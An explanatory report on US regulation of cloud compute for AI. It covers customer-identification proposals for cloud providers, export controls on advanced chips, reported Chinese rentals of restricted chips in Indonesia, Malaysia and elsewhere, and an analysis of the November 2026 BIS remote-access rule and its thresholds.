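Another problem was the definition of a foreign reseller, which covered a foreign person who has an account with a US provider and resells its service. A reseller that sold to a second reseller would have to verify the second one's identity, but the second apparently had no duty to identify its own customers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would at least look into subletting, but the scheme doesn't specify how many contracts down the provider should check. A simple addition to either scheme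 would be a contract term forbidding resale without the provider's consent, which would give the provider grounds to cut off the whole account.

A shell company, which exists on paper and does little or no business, can also hide an account's real owner. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury office that enforces know-your-customer rules for banks, had so much trouble with shell companies that it required companies registered in the United States to disclose who controls them. Egan and Heim expected this requirement, due to start in January 2024, to make hidden ownership less of a problem for compute as well. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so cloud providers can no longer rely on these disclosures to learn who controls an American shell company.

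A company with many small investors may have no one who owns 25 percent. Identifying the people behind it then depends on who has "substantial control". The Department was unsure what that phrase should mean, so it asked the public.

The proposal's beneficial ownership checks also wouldn't have collected the information needed for export controls. Providers would have identified the individuals behind a customer, but the chip rules restrict customers based on where their ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A provider could correctly identify every individual owner of a subsidiary and still have no record of where its ultimate parent is headquartered. A form designed for both purposes would have to include the full chain of parent companies.

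Egan and Heim do not expect any registry to stop a determined state-backed buyer. They suggest that government investigators make their own spot checks, which is feasible as long as only a few companies rent compute on this scale.

### American customers and foreign providers

Under the 2024 proposal, a US provider would collect information from American customers but would have to verify it only if a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or the customer resold the service to a foreigner. This follows from Order 13984, which concerns threats from abroad. But the provider would have to use unverified information to decide which customers are American and which are foreign. The Department recognised this problem and asked whether the data it proposed to collect would be good enough to tell them apart.

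The gap is even wider for compute thresholds, because California's law and the EU's both apply to American developers, but an American company that split a training run among several US providers would not have had to verify its identity with any of them. Any system for adding up training compute has to cover domestic customers. Egan and Heim's system does, but they think extending it beyond cloud providers to companies that train on their own chips would probably need a new executive order.

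The proposal also applied only to "US persons" who offer IaaS, and the Department stated that the foreign subsidiary of a US provider was not a US provider. Several commenters had argued that including subsidiaries would go beyond the order. A company in Asia could therefore rent from an American group's local subsidiary, or from a local firm with no American owner, and the proposal would not have required either one to check the company's identity.

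Egan and Heim point to the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, as a model for dealing with this. The task force sets common standards for customer checks by banks and publicly lists countries that fail to apply them. Financial intelligence units from 166 jurisdictions exchange information through a separate network. No comparable body exists for compute. When they wrote, estimates of the number of data centers worldwide with enough power for a large training run ranged from 335 to 1,325. American technology companies owned most of them, but Europe had about a quarter, and nobody knew exactly how many contained AI chips.

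Without an international agreement, the United States can still influence foreign providers through the hardware they buy. The November 2026 export rule expects chip exporters to keep records of a foreign data center's customer checks, according to National Law Review.

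## How companies barred from buying chips came to rent them

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but four years passed before it issued a rule written for chips that stay abroad and serve Chinese customers remotely. In the meantime, Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips arranged to use thousands of them in Indonesia and Malaysia. Lawyers generally thought this was legal, although BIS now argues that a 2023 rule already covered some of it.

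### Why computing capacity was not an export

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an exporter may need a license to send goods, software or technology abroad. "Technology" covers technical information such as plans and instructions. A customer who rents computing time sends data to a data center and gets results back, so it was unclear what, if anything, the provider was exporting.

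The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) addressed rented computing in an advisory opinion, a letter answering a company's or lawyer's questions about how the rules apply. It advised that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the export regulations, because the provider ships and transmits nothing to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. If the customer exported the results of its work, the provider did not count as the exporter.

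Under the opinion, a provider that sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished instructions for using the service, would still be exporting those. Americans also needed a license for any service they knew would directly help to make missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. But the letter to BIS described providers that could not see what their customers were running, and such a provider would rarely know enough for this restriction to apply. Treasury sanctions could separately forbid service to some customers.

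An older US export rule did restrict remote access. Exporters could send certain computers abroad without a license if no nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria used them, in person or remotely. BIS advised that this condition still applied to computers owned by a cloud provider, unless customers' work moved among so many machines that nobody could tell who was using which. It made this exception because the condition was impractical in such cases. That reason is much weaker for AI training, where a customer typically reserves thousands of chips for weeks and the provider knows which ones.

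Five years later, the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed online stores whose customers run software on the provider's server without downloading it. Repeating its earlier view, BIS reasoned that the foreign user sends data to an American server and receives the processed data, so no software leaves the country, though some technology might. BIS concluded that even foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption software this way without a license.

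Neither letter was about AI, and the 2009 opinion warned that different facts could lead to different obligations, but companies relied on the two letters as a general position. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

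### October 2022: a license for chips going to China

The controls of 7 October 2022 required a license to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China or Macau. They also restricted goods for use in Chinese supercomputers. The US government was worried about what China could do with the computing power, such as training AI models that help design weapons, but the license requirement depended on where the hardware went.

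A Chinese company could therefore still rent time on any of these chips outside China, including in the United States. It could rent from an American provider, another foreign provider or a Chinese one. A Chinese cloud company could also generally buy chips for its own data center in a third country, because the controls followed the destination of the chips and paid little attention to the owner's nationality. (Companies on the Entity List faced additional restrictions on buying.)

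A commenter told BIS that Chinese users could move their work to rented computers in other countries, and asked how the new controls fitted with BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it was "also concerned" and was still considering what to do, but it did not withdraw the opinions.

### October 2023: a license for chips going to Chinese companies

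The same document closed part of the gap. From 17 November 2023, an exporter needed a license if it knew that advanced chips were "destined for" a restricted company, even if they were going to a country for which no license was otherwise needed. Whether a company was restricted depended on where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered, so a Chinese cloud company could no longer get around the controls by having a Singaporean subsidiary buy the chips.

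BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centers in other countries to train their AI models. The rule also extended the ordinary license requirement to countries that raised concerns about national security or missile proliferation, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS would usually approve licenses for most of the newly added countries, but not for restricted companies there.

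National Law Review observes that the rule did not expressly extend to computing power supplied as a service. A Malaysian company might, for example, buy chips for its own data center and rent them to a customer in Shanghai. BIS had given a Chinese-owned cloud provider as its example of a target, and at the same time it was asking for public comments on cloud services. A provider who read this in 2023 had good reason to think that ordinary rental was still legal, but in 2026 BIS interpreted the rule differently.

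CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, answered the request for comments in January 2024 (CSET 2024). It thought BIS had already dealt with the greatest danger, since Chinese companies would probably rather send their data to a Chinese provider abroad than to a foreign one. American and other foreign providers could still serve Chinese customers, but CSET found little public evidence that they were doing so for frontier training. China's Data Security Law would make it hard for some Chinese companies to send their data abroad, and those working for the military would not want to.

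CSET advised against restricting rental. Under the regulations at the time, BIS would have had to extend its controls on the activities of "US persons", which don't apply to a foreign provider if no Americans are involved in the sale. Foreign providers could therefore avoid the restriction by taking Americans off their China sales teams, and they were acquiring the chips they needed to compete. Yotta, an Indian company, had ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to order another 16,000. CSET also expected a ban to help Chinese chip designers find customers and to deprive the US government of information about Chinese AI projects.

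These arguments were based on the assumption that few Chinese companies were renting chips. CSET did not expect that to last, because renting could grow as the chips available outside China pulled ahead of those inside. The contracts reported in 2025 and 2026 suggest that this happened.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, a new procedure for authorizing data centers abroad, and controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 advanced chips by the White House's estimate, without a license.

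The rule would have affected rental mainly through its limits on cloud providers. A company in Southeast Asia that wanted to build a very large cluster would have needed US permission, whoever its customers were. According to National Law Review, the rule's restrictions on AI models would also have limited cloud services to China. In practice, the rule did not change what a Chinese company could rent, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. Legal 500 notes that BIS had never enforced the rule before then and formally removed it only in November 2026.

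In May 2025, BIS issued guidance telling exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. This gave exporters a reason to question large buyers, but it did not limit how many chips a Chinese customer could rent. For the next eighteen months, at least on the usual reading of the law, a Chinese company could lawfully rent as many chips as a non-Chinese provider abroad could supply, provided the work did not fall under the weapons restrictions or sanctions. Some members of Congress wanted to close this gap by statute, and Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026.

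### Renting, smuggling and owning a data center abroad

The law treated these ways of getting computing power quite differently, though news reports often describe any Chinese use of restricted chips as evasion. The table leaves out the AI Diffusion Rule, which had no practical effect, and BIS's later reading of the 2023 rule.

| What happens | From October 2022 | From November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
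| A Chinese company rents chips from a non-Chinese provider abroad | Generally lawful | Generally lawful, as lawyers then understood the rule |
| A Chinese company buys chips for its own data center abroad | Generally lawful | Unlawful without a US license |
| Someone sends restricted chips on to China | Unlawful without a US license | Unlawful without a US license |

A Chinese-owned data center that bought its chips before November 2023 may have acquired them legally, while an identical one that bought them a year later may not have.

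Smuggled chips can also be rented out. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes a Bloomberg report about Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents out AI servers. According to Chinese tax invoices, Sharetronic obtained about 300 servers with restricted chips and sold them to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. Nobody has established where the servers came from. If somebody brought them into China without a license, renting them out there would not make the shipment legal.

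National Law Review asks why anyone would smuggle chips when they could apparently sell the same computing power to China legally. CSET's account of China's data rules suggests that one reason may be that some customers can't or won't send their data abroad, so they need chips at home. Smuggling did continue. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* reports that CNAS judged the volume still fairly low in late 2023, and that newspaper investigations in 2024 found widespread smuggling.

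In early 2025, Singapore was investigating suspected fraud involving servers that had been sent on to Malaysia and whose final destination was unknown. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that the minister K. Shanmugam thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips subject to US controls. The case concerned alleged diversion, so it isn't evidence of how many chips Chinese companies were renting.

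### What the import figures can show

The amount of hardware going to Southeast Asia was the clearest sign of a change. National Law Review writes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly cited among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. It links this to the data centers that companies built there to serve Chinese customers.

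But a place in the top ten doesn't show what happened to the chips. A data center in Malaysia may serve Malaysian or American customers as well as Chinese ones, and some of the chips may have been shipped on to China. Estimating the amount rented would require the providers' customer lists, which they don't publish.

According to a JPMorgan report cited by NDTV Profit, customers with Singapore billing addresses accounted for 8 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the US export controls and 22 percent in the years after. The rise does not necessarily mean that more chips were installed in Singapore, because a company can pay from an office there for servers that go straight to Malaysia. Nvidia stopped disclosing Singapore's share in July 2025.

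### The contracts in Indonesia and Malaysia

Individual contracts are better evidence of rental. The Wall Street Journal investigated the best-known case, that of INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* and PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked…* summarize the investigation.

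Nvidia sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server manufacturer in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold them in 32 server racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat reportedly bought them after securing INF Tech as a customer, and the chips went into operation in Jakarta. On the facts reported, only their computing power reached China, although PC Gamer wrote in its headline that the chips "made their way to China".

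Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement was legal. It was lawful rental as people understood the rules at the time, since an Indonesian company owned the chips and the customer received none of them. Two details could still cause trouble for the companies. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government put on its trade blacklist in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. And if Indosat bought the chips with a particular Chinese customer in mind, it is easier to argue that they were "destined for" that customer, in the wording of the 2023 rule.

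Each of the cluster's 32 racks holds 72 chips. National Law Review puts the processing power of one rack at about 2.6 million TPP, so the whole cluster has about 83 million. That is three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed one customer per year without a license. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, the cluster could perform 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks.

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, later planned a much larger rental. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), based on another Wall Street Journal report, describes the company working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to deploy about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia. The systems would contain roughly 36,000 chips and could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani was buying the servers, again from Aivres. As reported, the arrangement was still a plan in March 2026, and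 it was apparently lawful because ByteDance would rent from a non-Chinese provider. If all 36,000 chips were B200s, they could pass California's training threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks under the same assumptions.

In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers. The Malaysian government responded by checking whether companies were using the country to evade US controls, according to an AFP story published by Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The facts were unresolved at that point. If the engineers used chips rented from a non-Chinese owner, bringing the data by plane instead of sending it over the internet made no difference under US export law.

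### The allegations about Moonshot AI

NDTV Profit reported in 2026 that the Trump administration had alleged that Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was using Nvidia chips through data centers in East Asia. As described, the allegation is that Moonshot used the chips remotely. Whether that broke the law depends on who owned the data centers and how one reads the 2023 rule, so the case is unresolved.

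Some rented chips may have been in China itself, which would be more serious. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that, according to documents filed with regulators in Beijing, Moonshot had signed contracts in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip that the United States does not allow companies to sell to China without a license. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's China Spy Fallout Deepens* adds that, according to the filings, the servers were in China. If so, the question is how the hardware got there, even though Moonshot was only renting it.

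Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained a license. Moonshot disputed the accuracy of the filings, which no longer mentioned the company after Bloomberg contacted it. Whether the chips were diverted therefore remains unresolved. The filings valued the servers at 432 million yuan, or $64.8 million. Bloomberg valued each server at roughly 350 percent above the going rate in the United States, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. The difference could reflect the scarcity of restricted chips in China, but a high price alone does not prove smuggling.

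Moonshot also talked with at least one European data center about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which cites CNBC. Moonshot mainly wanted the chips for answering users' requests but had also asked about capacity for training. Such talks were lawful, and no contract had been reported.

According to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, Moonshot signed a $150 million deal in Indonesia to rent B300s from a Southeast Asian provider, with operations to begin as early as 2027. It wanted the capacity badly enough to promise to pay about half the price in advance, when 15 percent would have been typical. Moonshot reportedly walked away after BIS issued its new rule in November 2026. Nobody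 accused the parties of moving chips to China, and the rental appears to have been lawful.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, is the hardest case to classify because reports about it involve rental, Chinese ownership and smuggling. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors* traces it to 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company that state investors had backed, set up an offshore unit in Singapore. Megaspeed went on to spend roughly $2 billion on Nvidia chips.

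These details come from *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a New York Times investigation published in October 2025. Reporters visited sites in four countries, examined shipping records and interviewed more than 30 people. They found that Megaspeed had sent chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. According to the newspaper, this is not necessarily illegal, but it can be if done on behalf of a Chinese company. Two people familiar with Megaspeed told the reporters that US officials were examining whether it had diverted some of the chips to China.

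If Megaspeed was independent of its Chinese founder when it bought the chips, its remote services to Chinese customers look like the lawful rental in the INF Tech case. If its ultimate parent was still in China, then from November 2023 any exporter who knew this needed a license to supply it, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Any chips it sent to China needed a license regardless of who owned the company.

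Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China and said there was no evidence of smuggling. A physical inspection might settle whether the chips are still in Malaysia and Indonesia, but it could not show who ultimately owns Megaspeed. Investigators would need the company's ownership records from the date of each purchase to determine that.

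## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access

Under the US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, restricted companies can still rent advanced chips abroad, but rentals above a certain size require a license. The rule also makes the companies that sell and hold the hardware responsible for finding out who uses it. BIS issued it as an *interim final rule*, which binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027.

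*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that restricted companies could use rented computing power to train or run models for weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order. In its press release, BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

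### A license for the hardware

The main provision is a new section of the export regulations, § 744.24. Formally, it controls the movement of hardware, not the rental contract. A company needs a license to export advanced chips, ship them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows they are destined for a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted companies. The requirement applies to AI chips, servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips.

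The restricted headquarters locations are Macau and 22 arms-embargoed countries, by National Law Review's count. The countries include Russia and Iran, but all the large rentals reported so far involve China.

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan sells racks of Nvidia chips to a data center in Norway, which plans to rent most of them to a subsidiary of a Beijing company. The server maker needs a US license, even though neither it nor its buyer is American, because US export rules apply to the chips wherever they go. Foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts are normally exempt from those rules under a *de minimis* exemption. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that companies can't use this exemption if they know about the restricted use, so building the chips into a foreign server doesn't remove the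 license requirement.

The usual license exceptions don't apply, and BIS will decide each application case by case, which is milder than a presumption of denial, under which applicants should expect to be refused. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, BIS had already moved to case-by-case review in January 2026 for direct sales to China of two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, subject to a 25 percent tariff, a cap on volume and outside testing. How much rental the new rule prevents will depend on how BIS decides the applications.

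BIS can also notify a company that a particular shipment needs a license because the risk of restricted use is too high. This lets the agency act on intelligence that the exporter doesn't have.

The rule does not cover chips in the United States, which is a large gap. As National Law Review points out, these chips have not been exported, so § 744.24 does not apply to them. A restricted company can therefore rent 2,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the license requirement that would apply if it rented them in Norway. The customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would at least have required American providers to identify such customers, but the Department never made it binding.

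### What a seller has to find out

A seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the word keeps its usual broad meaning from export law. Even so, a seller that never asked about its buyer's customers could often truthfully say it didn't know.

Under the rule, to show that it didn't know of a prohibited use, the seller must obtain information on the data center's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS treats this as a warning sign. Unless the seller resolves it before going ahead, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

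The data center in Norway must therefore check its customers to be able to buy chips. The rule also requires data centers themselves to investigate their customers thoroughly, and a supplier that can't get the results takes a serious legal risk by delivering. Because the supply of chips depends on these checks, even providers without an American owner, most of which the 2024 proposal did not cover, have a strong reason to do them. A chip seller must also collect information about companies with which it has no contract, some of which may be customers of its competitors.

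The ownership check is wider than the restriction. A Singaporean company with a large Chinese shareholder is not restricted if it has no parent and its headquarters really are in Singapore, but the shareholder should still appear in the check. According to National Law Review, BIS wants this information so that companies can't avoid the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. Jones Day describes the license requirement as applying to companies that people in the listed countries own or control. The official text refers only to where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so Jones Day's description seems too broad.

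A seller that ships without a license must also tell the recipient that any later switch to the restricted use needs BIS's permission. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in paragraph (e) of the new section. The notice makes it hard for a data center operator to claim later that it did not know about the rule.

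### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

BIS gives the threshold only in TPP. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak, and multiplying by eight gives a TPP of 15,832. The threshold is therefore 758 chips:

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

National Law Review made the same conversion for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
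|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

As chips get faster, it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold. That is sensible if the aim is to limit computing power, but a fixed TPP threshold will also become a smaller share of the computing power that leading developers use.

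The rule doesn't relate its threshold to training compute. A rough calculation is possible because TPP already contains the chip's speed. Dividing by 16 gives the peak rate for 16-bit numbers, at least for chips such as the H100 whose speed halves when the numbers double in length:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

At 40 percent utilisation, for a year of 31.5 million seconds:

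7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A restricted company renting just under the US limit would therefore end the year slightly short of the EU's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP and cross it about three weeks later. With 8-bit numbers and everything else unchanged, the yearly total would double to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would pass the threshold after a little more than six months.

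The two thresholds are close by coincidence, but the comparison shows what kind of project fits under the US limit. A developer willing to wait could train a 10^25 FLOP model, but a 10^26 FLOP model would take more than ten years in 16-bit arithmetic. Finishing the 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would require about 39 times the computing capacity set by the threshold.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and expects more companies to reach it than would have reached the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26,900,000 TPP. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the older one limited what one customer could receive in a year and the new one limits what restricted companies can use at one time. The exact threshold hardly matters for the contracts that prompted the rule, because they far exceed it. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta has about seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 chips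 that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would have more than a hundred times the threshold if they were all B200s.

### Which customers and sites to add together

The threshold raises the question of which rentals to add together. Suppose the Norwegian data center rents 500 H100s to a company headquartered in Shanghai and another 500 to an unrelated company in Shenzhen. Each company has access to 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have access to 15.8 million.

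Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule doesn't make clear whether the operator has to combine the two. The definition of aggregate TPP explains how to add up chips but not customers. In the preamble, BIS refers to access for "an entity", which suggests counting each company separately. But WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data center, which suggests a combined total.

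Both readings are reasonable. BIS is worried about computing power on a scale that can train advanced models, and two unrelated companies with half that much each may not be able to train one. But an operator usually can't tell whether two customers are working on the same project, and with a combined total it doesn't need to know. BIS could clarify the point with one sentence in the final rule. Until it does, an operator that wants to be sure of complying has to use the combined total.

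The operator also has to decide which of its sites to count together. The threshold applies to a single data center or to *linked data centers*, meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The sites don't need to share a building or have a dedicated cable between them.

Most of the law firms join those three functions with "and", but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) joins them with "or". Cloud providers commonly copy data between sites as a backup, so if replication alone were enough, nearly all of a large provider's data centers would count as linked. If sites must do all three, two data centers that only hold copies of each other's files would count separately. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the definition to be technically difficult to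 apply and advises companies to document their method.

The rule counts by data center, so it does not add up what a customer rents from several unconnected operators. A training run split among cloud providers poses the same problem for the regulator. BIS could see the customer's total only by comparing records from different suppliers. The rule requires suppliers to be able to produce those records when asked, but not to report regularly to a central office.

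### The customer's own customers

The new section covers access provided "to or for" a restricted company, because the customer renting the chips may not be the one who benefits. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the preamble lists three situations in which an unrestricted customer's use can count as access for a restricted company: the customer trains models for that company, helps train them, or merely provides models to it.

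If the Norwegian data center rents 1,000 H100s to a Dutch developer, and the developer uses them all to train a model for a bank in Shanghai, the rule plainly applies. The rule is much harder to apply when the developer runs one model on those chips for thousands of businesses and a few of them are Chinese. The Chinese customers' requests might use 2 percent of the capacity or 80 percent, and the share could change every day. The data center usually can't see the requests, and the developer, which can, may not know where each customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered.

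Data centers will probably deal with this through contracts. A data center could require its customers to state whom they train models for, report changes and put the same terms in their own contracts. Existing agreements often lack such clauses, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that many companies will have to amend them. A contractual promise is weak evidence if the customer is dishonest, but it lets the operator end the service once it learns the truth.

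A bank that finances a data center abroad now also has to consider whether part of the expected revenue depends on a US license. Katten includes those who finance data centers among the companies that should review their customer relationships.

### Chips already in the data center

An ordinary export control applies only until the buyer receives the goods. With this rule, BIS also wanted to cover a data center that lawfully buys chips to serve European customers and rents them to a Chinese company a year later. The rule treats that change of use as an in-country transfer, which needs a license even though the chips stay in the same racks and the same company runs them. Whoever owns or operates the chips must get the license, even if they played no part in importing them. American operators have no exemption for their data centers abroad.

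Data centers that were already serving restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. An application still pending on that date is not enough. Only this requirement is delayed, although Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that all the requirements would start after 90 days. Under a separate exception, hardware already in transit on 19 November could be delivered under the old rules if it arrived within 30 days.

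The 90-day provision is the most loosely written part of the rule. It applies to data centers that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a phrase that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note is not expressly defined. BIS presumably means more than 12,000,000 TPP, and Jones Day read it that way. A data center that misses the deadline faces "future export restrictions", which could range from closer scrutiny to being unable to buy American chips.

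A provider with a large Chinese customer therefore faces risks over the winter whether it stops or continues service. It can't know how long BIS will take, the customer may have paid in advance, and switching off thousands of chips on the last day could breach the contract. If it continues without a license, it could lose access to the next generation of hardware, which is probably the greater danger for a cloud company.

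### The exception for recommendation systems

The license requirement doesn't apply if the restricted company uses the chips only for a *commercial recommender system*, which is software that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, such as the videos a social media app offers next. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

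According to the definition WilmerHale quotes, the exception covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for these purposes and excludes anything that generates new content. ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations, is an obvious candidate, but it would lose the exception if it also ran a chatbot on the same rented cluster.

Exclusive use is difficult to check from outside. A recommender system and a language model both run on AI chips, and a cloud provider doesn't normally see the customer's code. The traffic between servers and the pattern of load might reveal a large training run, as in the experiments on workload classification described earlier. They would be less useful for showing that a cluster is used only to recommend videos. The exception therefore relies heavily on customers to describe their use truthfully, although BIS at least learns from the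 report which customers to ask.

### Five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS believes chips sent there have an unusually high risk of ending up with prohibited users. Companies now need a license to send advanced chips to any of these countries or transfer them within one, regardless of what the chips are for or who rents them. BIS will consider, among other things, how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States.

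The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, suppliers must report their shipments to BIS every month. According to National Law Review, each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Over time, BIS will have a fairly complete list of what American companies have installed in the five countries, which it could compare with what inspectors or customs officers find.

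The two license requirements work independently, as the following cases show.

| Situation | Country license | Remote-access license |
|---|---|---|
| An Indonesian company buys chips for local customers | Needed | Not needed |
| An Indonesian company buys 2,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese company | Needed | Needed |
| An American company buys the same chips for Indonesia and rents them to a Chinese company | Not needed, but monthly reports | Needed |
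| A Norwegian company buys the same chips and rents them to a Chinese company | Not needed | Needed |

This gives American cloud companies an advantage in Southeast Asia, because they can expand there without waiting for the country license that their local competitors need. The advantage may not last, since the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent comments by the president about possible restrictions on data centers that US companies run abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

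BIS can add countries to the list. It also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licensing requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. Such pressure is unusual for a rule about private rental contracts. It reflects how much BIS depends on the host country for evidence, since US officials have no general right to enter a foreign data center, such as one in Johor.

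Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as another destination that requires a license, with an exception for certain approved companies. The Emirates are not among the five countries in BIS's summary. This may be because the rule also restored older license requirements for several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster reports, and the October 2023 controls already covered the Emirates.

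BIS had to restore the older system because it was repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, which had, on paper, replaced that system with a worldwide license requirement. The repeal removes the ranking of countries into tiers, the control on the weights of advanced models, and the special authorization for data centers. BIS kept the provision that extends its rules to chips made abroad with American technology. Without it, § 744.24 would apply to few leading AI chips, since most are made abroad.

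The data center in Norway can buy any number of chips without a US license as long as it can show that it doesn't serve restricted companies above the threshold. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the number of chips that many countries could obtain, whereas the new rule limits whom their data centers can serve. Removing the control on weights fits this approach because it leaves access to chips as the main thing that BIS regulates.

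The rule also tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers. A company that can no longer rent American chips would otherwise have more reason to design its own and have them made abroad.

### Did the 2023 rule already cover some rentals?

In the same document, BIS alarmed many companies by stating that an older provision, § 744.23, already requires a license to export advanced chips on behalf of a restricted company. BIS interprets the provision, which dates from October 2023, as covering chips for a data center where such a company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the total compute. BIS adds that companies that broke the provision should report themselves.

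National Law Review mockingly summarises this as the discovery that renting computing power to China had been illegal since 2023. That overstates BIS's position, at least as WilmerHale describes it, because the older provision applies only if the restricted company is the buyer or the main user.

| Data center | Used by one restricted company | New rule: more than 12,000,000 TPP | BIS's reading of the 2023 rule: more than 50% |
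|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | All 500 (7.9 million TPP) | Below | Above |
| 2,000 H100s | 1,500 (23.7 million TPP) | Above | Above |
| 10,000 H100s | 2,000 (31.7 million TPP) | Above | Below |

The 50 percent test covers small data centers that exist for one customer, and the new threshold covers large rentals in data centers with many customers. A provider that stays below 12,000,000 TPP may therefore still need a license.

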